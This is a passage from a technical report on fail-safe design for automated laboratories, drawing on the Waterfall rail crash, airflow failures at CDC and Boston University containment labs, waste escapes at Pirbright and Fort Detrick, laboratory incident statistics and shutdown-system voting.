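The standard gives two sets of times for freight trains. The table adds the distance a train would cover at the Waterfall crash speed of 117 km/h, or 32.5 metres per second.

| Time since last response | Driver alone | Distance at 117 km/h | Driver and observer | Distance at 117 km/h |
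|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 40 s | 1,300 m | 60 s | 1,950 m |
| Alarm sounds | 50 s | 1,625 m | 75 s | 2,440 m |
| Emergency brake comes on | 60 s | 1,950 m | 90 s | 2,925 m |

A train with an observer can travel almost a kilometre further before it brakes. An observer beside the driver should be more useful than a guard at the far end of the train, but the Waterfall crash is a reason to be wary of allowing that extra distance.

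### Choosing the timeout

At Waterfall, the driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 70 seconds before the train overturned. A device that braked after 60 seconds without driver input would have started braking with about 10 seconds left. The train had to lose about 10 km/h to get safely below its overturning speed. If the emergency brake slowed it at 1 m/s², that would take about three seconds once the brakes were fully on. A 90-second device would have applied the brakes about 20 seconds after the train overturned.

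A study for the Commission concluded that a vigilance device of the kind already fitted to another class of the state's trains would have prevented the crash. But the NSW Ministry of Transport cautions that a train could reach a dangerous speed on other stretches of track before even the fastest device finished its cycle.

In general, the timeout plus the time needed to stop must be shorter than the time from the last response to the harm. This favours a short timeout, but shortening it means more prompts and more spurious trips. With the lone-driver setting, a driver who touches no other control and responds to every light does so 90 times an hour, or 720 times in an eight-hour shift. If an alert driver misses a whole cycle once in 10,000, there will be a spurious trip about once every 14 shifts. Halving all the times saves 975 metres of travel at 117 km/h, but it doubles the number of prompts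 and causes a spurious trip about every seven shifts. The real rate would probably be higher still, because the driver would also have less time to react to each warning.

Frequent prompts may also produce automatic responses. A driver who presses the same button hundreds of times a shift could learn to do it while barely awake or thinking about something else. Pressing it would then show that the driver can still press a button, which the pedal did not show, but not that the driver is paying attention to the track.

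Counting ordinary driving actions as responses helps with both problems, because a busy driver sees fewer prompts and the actions are evidence of real driving. The standard also allows the times to vary with speed. For a train to start braking within one kilometre of the driver's last response, the timeout can be at most 31 seconds at 117 km/h, or 90 seconds at 40 km/h.

However, the ATSB suggests that vigilance devices may be less effective on busy city lines, where trains run close together and drivers have more to do. ARTC requires new suburban trains to have a dead-man control and a train stop, which brakes a train that passes a red signal, but does not require a vigilance device.

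The Commission recommended at least two independent engineering defences against driver incapacitation on every train. It also recommended automatic train protection, which monitors the hazard itself, the train's speed, and brakes if it is too high, without needing to detect whether the driver is awake. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), by Australia's national rail safety regulator (ONRSR), lists the first recommendation as implemented and the second as still open 13 years after the Commission's final report.

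### From train drivers to laboratory supervisors

A laboratory that treats an open dashboard or a logged-in account as supervision makes the same mistake the railway made with the pedal. A button to acknowledge alerts is better, but a supervisor can press it without reading the alert or set up a program to press it. A response that requires looking at the experiment, such as entering the temperature of a vessel or choosing which of two samples to keep, would be stronger evidence of supervision. These checks take more effort and will cause more false alarms, so they make most sense before hazardous steps.

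A second person can also be an unreliable backup in a laboratory. Many laboratories would call a colleague if the supervisor did not answer, but that colleague, like the guard, may not be following the run and may hesitate to stop someone else's experiment. The call is still worth making, but the controller should start its automatic response at the same time instead of waiting for an answer.

The timeout should depend on the experiment, not on the timing of the railway device. A driver has to act every few minutes to keep a train safe, but many experiments can run for hours without instructions. Nobody could answer a prompt every 40 seconds all night, and a supervisor at home is expected to be asleep. If a vessel would become dangerous 20 minutes after its cooling failed, and making it safe takes five minutes, the controller can wait at most 15 minutes for a reply to its alert. If the supervisor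 cannot reliably answer within that time, the laboratory should treat the run as unsupervised from the start.

The biggest difference is that a stopped train is usually safe because the rest of the railway protects it, while a stopped experiment, such as a reacting mixture that has lost its cooling, may have no such protection. At Waterfall, the wreck interfered with the track circuits on the neighbouring line, which turned a signal red and stopped an oncoming train with about 800 passengers some 4 km away.

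A laboratory can therefore copy the earlier stages of the railway's cycle, using actions as well as warnings, but not the single emergency brake at the end. After one unanswered alert, the controller could pause before starting any new steps, which does little harm if the supervisor is merely slow to reply. After a second, it could move the experiment to its safe state.

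## Loss of power and airflow: the CDC's high-containment laboratories in Atlanta

A laboratory that handles dangerous germs needs its ventilation to keep working even after every experiment has stopped. Between 2007 and 2012, Building 18, a new $214 million laboratory building at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, lost its protective airflow at least four times. CDC officials said in 2012 that nobody had linked the laboratories to any contamination, but the failures are relevant to any controller that can switch equipment off.

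### Biosafety levels

American laboratories follow a manual called *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which the CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes* (2021) dates the fifth edition to 2009 and the sixth to 2020. The manual defines four biosafety levels, each a combination of working practices, safety equipment and building design. Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, summarises them in testimony to Congress:

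- Level 1 is for agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults.
- Level 2 is for agents that spread through cuts, swallowing or contact with the eyes, nose or mouth.
- Level 3 is for agents that may spread through the air and cause serious or fatal infections, such as anthrax.
- Level 4 is for agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease and have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola.

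Levels 3 and 4 count as high containment, and both depend on controlling the air.

### How airflow keeps germs in a room

One fan blows air into the laboratory and a stronger one pulls air out. Suppose the supply fan delivers 900 cubic metres an hour and the exhaust fan removes 1,000. The other 100 cubic metres come in through the gaps around the doors, so a germ floating towards a gap meets air flowing the other way. Designers make the pressure fall in steps from the corridor to an anteroom to the laboratory, so that the dirtiest room has the lowest pressure.

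The exhaust air passes through a HEPA filter, a dense mat of fibres that traps very fine particles. The CDC's level 4 laboratories have two of these filters on the exhaust side and one on the supply side. A filter needs no power, but it cleans only the air that the fans move through it.

The CDC calls this system a secondary barrier. The primary barriers are closer to the germs, such as sealed centrifuges, protective suits and biosafety cabinets (ventilated enclosures for handling the material). The manual ranks good laboratory practice above both.

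### When the exhaust fan fails

If the exhaust fan in the example stops while the supply fan keeps running, 900 cubic metres of unfiltered air an hour must leave through the gaps around the doors. That is nine times the earlier flow, and in the wrong direction.

Tradeline (2014), a publisher on laboratory buildings, describes how a bad pressure sensor led to this condition. The building automation system, the software that runs the ventilation, slowed the exhaust fans as expected, but the supply fans kept running. The pressure lifted the suspended ceiling by 2½ inches (about 6 cm) and damaged gas pipes. A ceiling that weighs 5 kg per square metre lifts at only about 50 pascals, or one two-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The system logged a failed exhaust fan but showed everything else as normal, and it would have kept the room at high pressure indefinitely.

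The manual requires that "under failure conditions the airflow will not be reversed". It leaves the means to the designers. NIH has a more detailed design manual for its own buildings, to which NIH (2019) published a guide that it revised in July 2025. In a laboratory with the usual equipment, the response to a failed exhaust fan goes roughly as follows:

1. A spare exhaust fan takes over, if the laboratory has one.
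2. If none does, an interlock shuts off the supply fans, so that nothing pushes air out of the room.
3. Dampers, which are motorised flaps in the ducts, close and seal the room.
4. Alarms sound, and staff finish handling any germs, put them in safe storage and leave.

The room then has no deliberate airflow in either direction, which engineers call a static condition. This is worse than steady inward flow but much better than outward flow. The order and speed of the steps matter. Tradeline warns that even variable-speed fans cannot slow down quickly enough to protect the ducts when sealing dampers close, so laboratories also need pressure-relief dampers.

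### Testing for failure

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, requires level 3 laboratories to test these responses before they open. Engineers have to check what happens when an exhaust fan fails, when a power failure stops the supply and exhaust together, and when normal power returns. The return of power needs its own test because a supply fan that starts before the exhaust fan would push air out of the room.

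A laboratory passes if no air from inside it gets all the way across the containment boundary. A brief, weak rise in pressure alone does not count as a failure. If the instruments record one, engineers can repeat the test with a smoke stick, or dry ice in water, at the foot of the closed door and see which way the vapour moves. According to Tradeline, many systems do not record pressure often enough to catch such a rise, so a laboratory may be unable to prove that its airflow never reversed.

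After that, the laboratory needs to repeat the failure tests only after a major change to the ventilation or a major problem with it. Each year it must check that alarms work, that air flows inward and that the cabinets and filters still meet their standards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety*, based on the manual's sixth edition, includes the same yearly checks of alarms and filters. A laboratory could therefore go years without testing what happens when the power fails.

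A change to the building automation software counts as major and may require new failure tests. This is a practical reason to keep an AI controller from adjusting the ventilation, since each adjustment to the program could invalidate the evidence that the laboratory fails safely.

### The outage of June 2007

On 8 June 2007, lightning struck in and around Building 18, and the building lost both main and backup power. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the outage and published its fuller report in 2009.

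Some time earlier, construction workers on an adjacent site had cut a buried grounding cable, which is meant to carry stray current safely into the earth. Nobody managing the building had noticed. With the cable cut, the lightning tripped the building's two main circuit breakers, which disconnected it from both the electricity company's supply and the CDC's backup generators.

Staff found the breakers in the basement and tried to reset them by hand, but a safety interlock held them open. Checking the electrical system and restoring power took about an hour. Meanwhile, batteries ran essentials such as emergency lighting, but not the fans that kept the laboratories at low pressure.

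The breakers had correctly cut the power after detecting too much current leaking to earth, which can electrocute somebody or start a fire. But this also turned off the containment airflow, which shows that a device can put one system into its safe state while taking another system out of its own.

The level 4 laboratories had not yet opened and contained no germs. Six weeks later, CDC (2007) said that the outage had threatened neither workers nor the community, because its laboratories have several levels of containment. It added that most of its physical security controls do not need electricity.

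### Backup power that had not proved itself

During the design of Building 18, some CDC engineers had questioned the plan to use generators at a central plant that also served other buildings. They preferred a simpler arrangement with generators near the laboratory. Rhodes reports that some outside experts wanted level 4 laboratories to have a backup for the backup, as nuclear power plants do.

The CDC said the building's full backup system was still waiting for other construction projects to be finished. After the outage, it commissioned a campus-wide study and concluded that central generators would be more reliable and cheaper than separate ones. That may be right, because a few large generators are easier to maintain than many small ones. But central generators also create more ways for one fault to affect several buildings.

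Two more incidents followed. On a Friday in January 2008, construction work damaged the building's grounding again. This time people saw it happen, but the repair had to wait until the following week. The power stayed on, although another lightning strike could have caused a second outage.

On 11 July 2008, a bird flew into a transformer on the campus and cut the power to buildings with level 3 laboratories. One backup generator failed, which caused the others to fail, and the fans stopped again for about an hour. Level 3 work in Building 18 had begun by then, so the building now contained germs, though GAO does not say whether anyone was handling them at the time.

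The CDC told the auditors that it tested its backup system every month, and it gave them calculations of the system's expected reliability. It could not document any real outage in which the generators had worked as designed. They may have worked in some outages, but a generator that starts in a planned test may still fail when a breaker is open or a neighbouring generator breaks down.

The CDC also reported that its campus power was 99.9997% reliable from 2000 to 2008, with about 10 hours of outages in 78,840 hours. Those hours give a reliability of 99.987%, with about 40 times as much time without power as the CDC's percentage implies, although outages still averaged only a little over an hour a year.

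### Air in the wrong corridor

Airflow can also fail while the power is on. In May 2007, a month before the lightning strike, the ventilation in Building 18 malfunctioned and pulled air out of a level 3 laboratory into a clean hallway. *CDC action at germ lab questioned* (Young, 2008) reported that the CDC tested nine workers for exposure to the bacteria that cause Q fever. A year later, staff were still working behind a door sealed with duct tape.

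On 16 February 2012, visitors were walking along a clean corridor in the same building without protective equipment. When a laboratory door closed, a CDC safety inspector felt "a very noticeable puff of air" from a slit in the door's window, according to his email quoted in East Idaho News' *CDC Under Attack for ‘Serious’ Air Containment Problems*. AP's *Airflow problems for CDC bioterror lab* reported repeated airflow problems, citing government documents and emails, and a congressional committee asked the CDC for its records.

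The CDC replied that the laboratory was clean and not in use, and that nobody had been in danger. It also told Todd and McConnell (*Congress investigates air leak at CDC lab*) that the animals inside were in filtered cages.

CIDRAP News, which covers infectious diseases, asked two biosafety specialists to assess the reports for *Biosafety experts comment on reported CDC lab problems* (2012). One of them, Joseph Kanabrocki of the University of Chicago, said that even good ventilation may take a few seconds to recover when a fan fails. He did not consider such brief pressure changes dangerous in themselves. He also thought that a change in the manual had caused confusion. An earlier edition warned against "sustained" outward pressure, while the fifth said that the air must not reverse, which some people took to forbid even a one-second reversal.

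John Keene, a former president of the American Biological Safety Association, said that no definition of "sustained" had ever existed and that each laboratory had to decide for itself based on its work. That is reasonable when a person can judge the circumstances, but a controller needs a time limit that somebody has set in advance for each type of experiment. The limit might be a few seconds while a tube is open and longer while everything is sealed.

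Both specialists were more puzzled by reports that the laboratory opened directly onto the corridor. CDC records suggested that the agency had left out the planned anterooms because of costs and delays. The federal test counts an anteroom as part of the contained area, so a laboratory can still pass if a small puff of air escapes into one. Without an anteroom, that air goes straight into a public corridor.

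### How much danger the failures caused

The CDC's parent department told GAO that nobody would have been at risk even if the level 4 laboratories had been running in June 2007. The rooms would have been sealed with the fans off, because the doors and walls were airtight and the filters would have let almost no air through without a fan to drive it. Cabinets and suits would have protected the workers.

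GAO replied that the CDC was "missing the point". The auditors accepted that the CDC had several layers of protection and softened their draft's warning about "devastating consequences", but they objected that one layer had been broken without anybody knowing. If people judge a system only by whether germs escape, they can lose several layers before they find out. GAO recommended that laboratories test each layer separately and on a regular schedule. The CDC did not change its view of the danger, but its decision to start testing the grounding every year is consistent with that recommendation.

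The CDC is probably right that these particular failures posed little danger. As Kanabrocki explained, air from a laboratory is harmful only if it contains germs, which would require a large spill outside a cabinet during the failure. If a laboratory has one such spill every ten years, outages are as common as on the CDC's campus, and spills and outages are unrelated, a spill will coincide with an outage about once in 80,000 years.

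But a power cut can also cause a spill. A person may drop a flask when the lights go out, and an open-fronted cabinet protects its user only while its fan is running. If one outage in 1,000 caused a spill, and each outage lasted an hour, a laboratory would have a spill during an outage about once in 900 years. That is still rare for one laboratory, but it is nearly 90 times as frequent as the first estimate, and it would happen more often across many laboratories.

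Robots could make a power failure more likely to leave samples exposed. A person can still put the lid on a tube by flashlight, but a robot arm stops with the open tube in its gripper, and the tube stays open until somebody arrives.

### A network fault in Boston

A similar failure at Boston University in March 2016 began in the computer network. The university's *NEIDL Ventilation Monitoring Was Temporarily Halted* reports that a part in a network switch failed at 8 p.m. and flooded the building automation system with data. Staff at the control centre could no longer monitor the ventilation, the control panels stopped communicating properly, and the exhaust fans shut down.

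The level 3 rooms went to positive pressure, and their monitors indicated that unfiltered air was being pushed out. The level 4 rooms stayed airtight because each had a controller with its own pressure monitors. When the pressure rose, these controllers closed the dampers without relying on the network. Staff restored normal operation at 4:45 the next morning. No research was under way during the failure, the level 3 laboratories had been cleaned, and their germs were locked in freezers.

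This kind of failure is more worrying for an automated laboratory because one broken part cut off monitoring and disabled the airflow at the same time. A controller that treated the lost signal as an ordinary loss of supervision might have continued its current step in a room that was leaking air. The level 4 rooms were protected by local equipment that could measure the danger and act on it. A watchdog belongs beside the machine it stops for the same reason.

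The engineers who reviewed the incident suggested a hard-wired interlock that would shut off the supply fans whenever the exhaust stopped. Such an interlock would also have prevented the lifted ceiling that Tradeline describes.

### What to stop and what to leave running

The safest state for a high-containment laboratory requires power, because the exhaust must keep running and sensors must keep checking that air flows inward. A command that cuts power to everything, as a category 0 stop does for a single machine, would remove this protection when something else has already gone wrong. The laboratory therefore needs separate stops for the experiments and the building.

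An emergency stop on a robot should halt the robot and any other machinery that could injure someone. It should not affect the room ventilation, cabinet fans, freezers or liquid waste treatment. The AI controller should be able to read the room pressure but have no command that turns off a fan or opens a damper. It should also rely on the measured pressure difference between the laboratory and the corridor rather than the reported status of the fans, which looked almost normal while the ceiling was rising.

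| Event | Experiments | Building systems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors out of reach, airflow normal | Close open containers, store samples, start nothing new | No change |
| Exhaust fan fails and a spare takes over | Open nothing until the pressure is steady | Switch fans without reversing the air |
| All exhaust lost | Close containers and stop | Supply off, dampers closed, alarms on |
| Power returns | Stay stopped until a person has checked | Exhaust starts before supply |

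The malfunction of May 2007 showed that keeping the fans on is not always right. If air is flowing outward and the exhaust cannot reverse it, sealing the room is better. Simple local equipment, like the room controllers in Boston, should control the response, because it must happen within seconds and without depending on the AI.

The experiments also have to stay safe if the fans stop. The CDC says its filters hold back air for "certain periods of time" in a sealed room, but doesn't say how long. Its outages lasted about an hour, but the one in Boston lasted nearly nine, so an unattended laboratory should plan for an outage of at least a whole night. It can prepare by keeping as few containers open as possible and giving the robot enough battery power to close them.

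That battery can be small. Running a 15-kilowatt exhaust fan for an hour takes 15 kilowatt-hours. A robot arm that draws 500 watts and needs two minutes to cap a tube and put it down uses about 1/900 as much energy. A laboratory that cannot afford batteries for its fans could still buy enough for its robots to cap their tubes and put them down, which is the movement that matters most.

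## Escapes through drains and waste: Pirbright, Fort Detrick and the incident records

Germs can escape through a laboratory's drains even when its air flows inward. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a research site in southern England, and infected cattle a few kilometres away, probably after leaking from a buried pipe. In 2018 a flood at Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland, led to a spill of unsterilised laboratory wastewater. In both cases, the first sign of a problem came from outside the laboratories.

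### The pipe between two treatments

Foot-and-mouth disease causes painful blisters in cattle, sheep and pigs, and it spreads very easily. In 2007 the Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a publicly funded research laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine company, worked with the live virus in neighbouring facilities at Pirbright. After an outbreak that year, the government asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to inspect the site and a group led by Brian Spratt to review the science.

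*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) describes two treatments for liquid waste. Each organisation first disinfected its own waste with chemicals such as citric acid. The waste then ran through underground pipes to a plant operated by IAH, which added caustic soda and held the mixture for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer. Live virus could survive the first treatment, so the pipes counted as part of the containment.

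Far more virus could survive at Merial than at IAH. IAH's experiments used small amounts, while Merial grew two 6,000-litre batches that July. Its site director thought perhaps a tenth of the virus stayed in the leftover cell debris. Spratt estimated that even if the citric acid destroyed 99.99% of that, about a billion infectious units would have gone down the pipe. Nobody had tested how well the acid worked on such thick waste.

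Some of the pipes were about 50 years old, and a survey for HSE found tree roots, corrosion and misaligned joints. The drain had to contain live virus, so defects that would not have been a major concern in an ordinary drain mattered here. One manhole could also overflow if Merial's pumps delivered waste faster than the pipe could carry it away.

How the virus reached the farm is less certain. Heavy rain on 20 July may have brought it to the surface, where trucks for a building project were crossing the ground above the pipe. Security cameras recorded about 1,000 vehicle movements on and off the IAH site around when the first herd probably caught the disease. Spratt considers this route the most likely, but stresses that no experiment has shown that live virus reached the soil. The pipes had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak, so the leak alone does not explain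 why one happened that July.

HSE reached a similar conclusion. It could not be certain which laboratory was the source, but thought live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007).

### Four organisations and one repair

IAH, Merial, Defra (the farming ministry) and the research council that owned the site had been writing to each other about replacing the pipes since 2003. They had not agreed on the cost, the specification or how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for, and changes to the plans for rebuilding the site delayed them further. Merial's site director believed live virus was very likely entering the pipe, but IAH's safety officer did not know this.

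Defra licensed and inspected both laboratories, but it also paid for about 65% of IAH's work. A second agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, and it and Defra did not exchange reports. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* quotes Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations after the outbreak. He thought an independent regulator that had seen Merial's letters about the drains would have made sure the drains worked.

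An automated laboratory in a shared building could have the same problem, because its controller may have data only on the waste leaving its own instruments. Somebody has to give it a figure for how much live material the later treatment can handle, and that figure should limit the size of the experiments it may choose. If a disinfectant kills a fixed percentage of the material, an experiment a thousand times larger sends a thousand times as much live material down the drain.

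### How the outbreak came to light

Merial discharged debris from the first batch on 22 and 23 July. On 29 July somebody noticed signs of illness in cattle 4.5 km from the site, and officials confirmed the disease on 3 August. If that discharge was the source, nobody recognised the escape for 11 days. The laboratories' equipment showed no cause for concern, and HSE later found no fault in the air pressure or the filters on the outgoing air.

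The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* reports that foot-and-mouth disease reached eight farms in August and September. The authorities culled thousands of animals, according to Christian Today's *Report says foot and mouth blamed on 'shabby' lab*, and the European Union imposed a temporary ban. Iain Anderson, who led a later government review, found that a second accidental leak in November showed that communication at the site was still inadequate.

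### The flood at Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick houses the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), which works with Ebola, anthrax and other dangerous germs. Its wastewater also went through two treatments. Staff were supposed to disinfect infectious liquids before pouring them away, and a steam plant dating from 1953 then heated the water before it went to a river. The plant's replacement, which cost more than $30 million, had failed beyond repair in 2016.

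In *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*, an excerpt from a 2023 book, Young reconstructs what happened from official records. On 17 May 2018, after heavy storms, workers found the plant's basement filling with water. Pumps in the floor pushed the water into the waste tanks, which had cracks along their tops, so laboratory waste spilled back onto the floor. Staff normally kept the tanks about half full because of the cracks, but the flood made that impossible.

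More rain was coming, so the base moved waste into outdoor tanks to make room. Those tanks had an automatic shut-off to prevent overfilling, but it was no longer active. On 25 May one tank overflowed for up to three hours, spraying 2,000 to 3,000 gallons (about 7,500 to 11,000 litres) over a containment wall and onto grass near an open storm drain. The drain leads to a creek in the city of Frederick.

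An employee of another agency saw the spray and reported it that morning. Workers did not check until noon, when they saw nothing. They looked again at 2 p.m. and took no further action. Five days later, after a holiday weekend, the same employee sent photographs to the base's safety manager. No one told state and local authorities until the day after that. In a statement in WFMD's *Ft. Detrick Making Repairs To Steam Sterilization Plant*, the base confirmed the flood and a leak outside the containment wall.

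The spill released wastewater that had not been through the steam plant, but nobody has shown that it contained live germs. USAMRIID's tests were all negative, but Young points out that staff took five swabs about a week after the spill, when rain had already diluted whatever was there. The institute later tested the disinfectant in its drains, but the laboratories were empty at the time. Young still considers the risk to the public probably low, because floodwater would have diluted any germs. That seems right, but the tests were too few and too late to rule out an escape.

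### The replacement system and the suspension of 2019

Fort Detrick's steam sterilization plant closed permanently in June 2018, according to the base's *Steam Sterilization Plant Frequently Asked Questions*. After months without research, USAMRIID began treating its wastewater with chemicals instead of steam. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019) reports that the Federal Select Agent Program suspended USAMRIID's registration on 18 July 2019, which stopped its work on the most dangerous germs and toxins.

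Maryland Matters, citing the New York Times, reports that inspectors in 2019 found leaks and mechanical problems in the new system, and that staff were not following its procedures consistently. ClearanceJobs' *Fort Detrick USAMRIID Biological Disease Research Lab Shutdown by CDC* (2019) adds that some workers had not completed their periodic recertification training. Both the CDC and the institute said that nobody had found germs outside the laboratories.

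An Army spokeswoman told Research Professional News that the chemical system had "substantially increased the complexity of operating in containment laboratories". The steam plant had heated whatever reached it, even if someone upstream had made a mistake. The chemical system depended more on people following each step. A backup treatment can therefore be more fragile than the one it replaces, and a controller should run fewer and smaller experiments while the laboratory relies on the backup.

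### What the incident records count

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and news reports. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, four of which stayed inside the building.

| Cause | Infections (309) | Escapes (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | 69% | 10 (63%) |
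| Needlestick, spill, splash, broken vial or bite | 17% | None listed |
| Engineering failure | No such category | 1 (6%) |
| Unknown or not stated | 13% | 5 (31%) |

These figures suggest that people cause far more accidents than equipment does, but the figures depend heavily on the categories used. Blacksell and colleagues had no category for infections caused by broken equipment, and they counted suspected as well as proven breaches of procedure. Pirbright is the one engineering failure among the escapes, and another reviewer could have blamed it on the people who put off the repair.

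One bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, also accounts for half of the infections, many in teaching laboratories, and 150 of the procedural errors. Without it, the share of procedural errors falls to about 41%. Blacksell and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of level 3 and 4 laboratories in which most incidents involved equipment or infrastructure failures.

US laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, according to the latest Federal Select Agent Program figures, published in 2025. The term "release" includes exposures of workers as well as escapes. Of these releases, 231 involved an exposure, and 945 people received medical checks or treatment. Nobody fell ill, and nothing spread outside a laboratory. The programme gives equipment failure, spills, bites and needlesticks as examples of causes, but does not say how common each one was. Of the 945 people, 876 were at sites that had not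 registered to work with the germs the programme regulates, such as clinical laboratories, which may identify a dangerous germ only after handling the sample.

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people. The rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, up from 61.5 the year before, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *2024 Annual Surveillance Report on Exposure Incidents*, which also lists one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. INSPQ's *Surveillance des expositions*, a poster on the same data, gives 167 root causes for the 71 incidents, an average of more than two each. This is probably more realistic than giving each incident a single cause, but it means that the Canadian shares would not be comparable with those in the table.

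All these records come mainly from laboratories where people handle the samples. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common type of incident involved needles and other sharp objects, at 27%. Robots should prevent many such injuries, so equipment will probably cause a larger share of the accidents that remain. For example, if people's mistakes cause 85 of every 100 accidents and equipment causes 15, automation that prevents 80% of the mistakes and changes nothing else would leave 17 accidents from mistakes and 15 from equipment. The equipment's share would rise from 15% to 47%.

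### How much goes unreported

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, as Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* explains. Blacksell and colleagues therefore had to rely on published accounts, which favour serious cases, and warn that their figures may be "the tip of the iceberg". A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), extends the period to 2024 and finds 712 infections. It concludes that most causes are unknown or under-reported, which is another reason to doubt the 69% figure.

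Canada gives a rough idea of how many infections the published accounts miss, because reporting is compulsory there. Blacksell and colleagues found published accounts of three Canadian infections in 22 years. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people affected by incidents between 2016 and 2024, of whom 3.4%, or about 36, developed an infection. That is about four a year, compared with one every seven years in the published accounts. The periods differ and the official figure may include suspected cases, but these differences can't explain a nearly thirtyfold gap.

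Even compulsory reporting covers only what somebody notices. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes a student in Singapore who caught SARS in 2003 while working with West Nile virus. It attributes the infection to samples that also contained the SARS virus, a contamination revealed by the student's illness.

### Failures that trip no sensor

A controller can respond to a missed heartbeat signal or a change in air pressure, but a leaking drain causes neither. The largest escape in Blacksell and colleagues' review happened in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, where the use of expired disinfectant led to 10,528 infections. A flow meter would give the same reading for expired disinfectant as for fresh.

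More sensors would help only with larger leaks. Pirbright already metered the waste leaving Merial, because IAH charged for treatment by the cubic metre. A second meter at the treatment plant could have revealed a large leak. But Merial discharged about 20 cubic metres a day, so a 1% metering error would have hidden a leak of 200 litres a day, and rainwater seeping into the pipes would have hidden larger ones.

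A better default is to treat all waste as infectious until a measurement shows that the treatment has worked. An interlock would keep the discharge valve shut until the waste had spent long enough at the required temperature or chemical strength, and the valve would close if the power or the signal failed. Spratt recommended a similar rule for Pirbright. Until the pipes were secure, the site should do no live virus work unless the waste was completely inactivated before it entered them, which would make a leak much less dangerous.

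Holding waste takes space, however. Merial's collecting tank held only a few cubic metres. If it held four, the average flow would have filled it in about five hours. Fort Detrick hoped to free 80,000 gallons of space, which normal flow would have filled in less than three days even without the floodwater. A controller that closes the valve must therefore also stop the lab from producing waste. It should not start a run unless the tank has room for all the waste from that run.

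### What a controller could begin

The table sets out what people did in the two cases and how much of it a controller could start by itself.

| Response | What happened | What a controller could begin | What needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold waste | IAH told Merial to stop discharging after the rain of July 2007 | Close the discharge valve and track the free space | Deciding how to treat and release the waste |
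| Suspend work | IAH stopped work in restricted areas for a day in August 2006, when rain overloaded the treatment plant | Start no experiment that produces waste | Repairs, and the decision to resume |
| Notify authorities | Fort Detrick told state and local officials six days after the spill | Alert named staff at once and send them the data | Judging what happened and making the official report |
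| Look for escaped germs | Fort Detrick took five swabs; officials inspected livestock near Pirbright | Preserve records and stored samples | Inspecting pipes, sampling soil and restricting farms |

The first two responses are safe to automate because they are easy to reverse and do little harm if the alarm is false. Notification is harder to automate. US rules require laboratories to report a release immediately, but regulators who received every automatic alarm might soon ignore them. The controller could alert the laboratory's safety officer first, then a deputy if the officer did not reply within a set time.

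The controller also needs a way to receive reports from people outside. At Fort Detrick, the workers who answered the first call saw no spray and treated the matter as closed. A leak report could instead stop all transfers into the tank until somebody compared the amount pumped in with the amount still there. The spill was 4 to 6% of the tank's capacity, a loss that a reasonably accurate level gauge could have shown even after the spraying stopped.

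## Attacks on shutdown systems: the Triton malware and bypassed machine guards

People sometimes disable safety systems on purpose. In 2017 intruders attacked the equipment that would shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Far more often, factory workers bypass a machine guard because it slows them down. Designers of automated laboratories have to plan for both, because either can leave a laboratory running at night with no working way to stop it.

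### How a safety instrumented system works

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that shuts the process down when it nears a dangerous condition. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), a presentation on the main standard for these systems, divides each into sensors, a logic solver and final elements. On a heated reactor, the sensors measure the temperature, and the logic solver, a computer or relay, compares it with a limit. The final element might be a spring-loaded valve on the fuel line that closes if it loses its signal or air supply.

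A shutdown system can fail by shutting down when nothing is wrong, which is obvious at once, or by missing a real emergency. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that a fault that would cause the second kind of failure can stay hidden until somebody tests the system.

### Voting: two out of three

Engineers can reduce both kinds of failure by installing several sensors and combining their readings by vote. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) starts from a single device that fails in 3.3% of emergencies. Suppose each sensor also gives a false alarm once in ten years, a repair takes a week, and the sensors fail independently.

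| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 30 | Once in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1 in 920 | Once in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 15 | Once in 2,600 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 1 in 310 | Once in 870 years |

With three sensors, the system misses an emergency only if at least two are stuck. If each is stuck with probability p, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.32%. A spurious trip requires one sensor to give a false alarm, which happens about 0.3 times a year, and another to do the same during the week the first is being repaired. The chance of that second false alarm is about 1 in 260.

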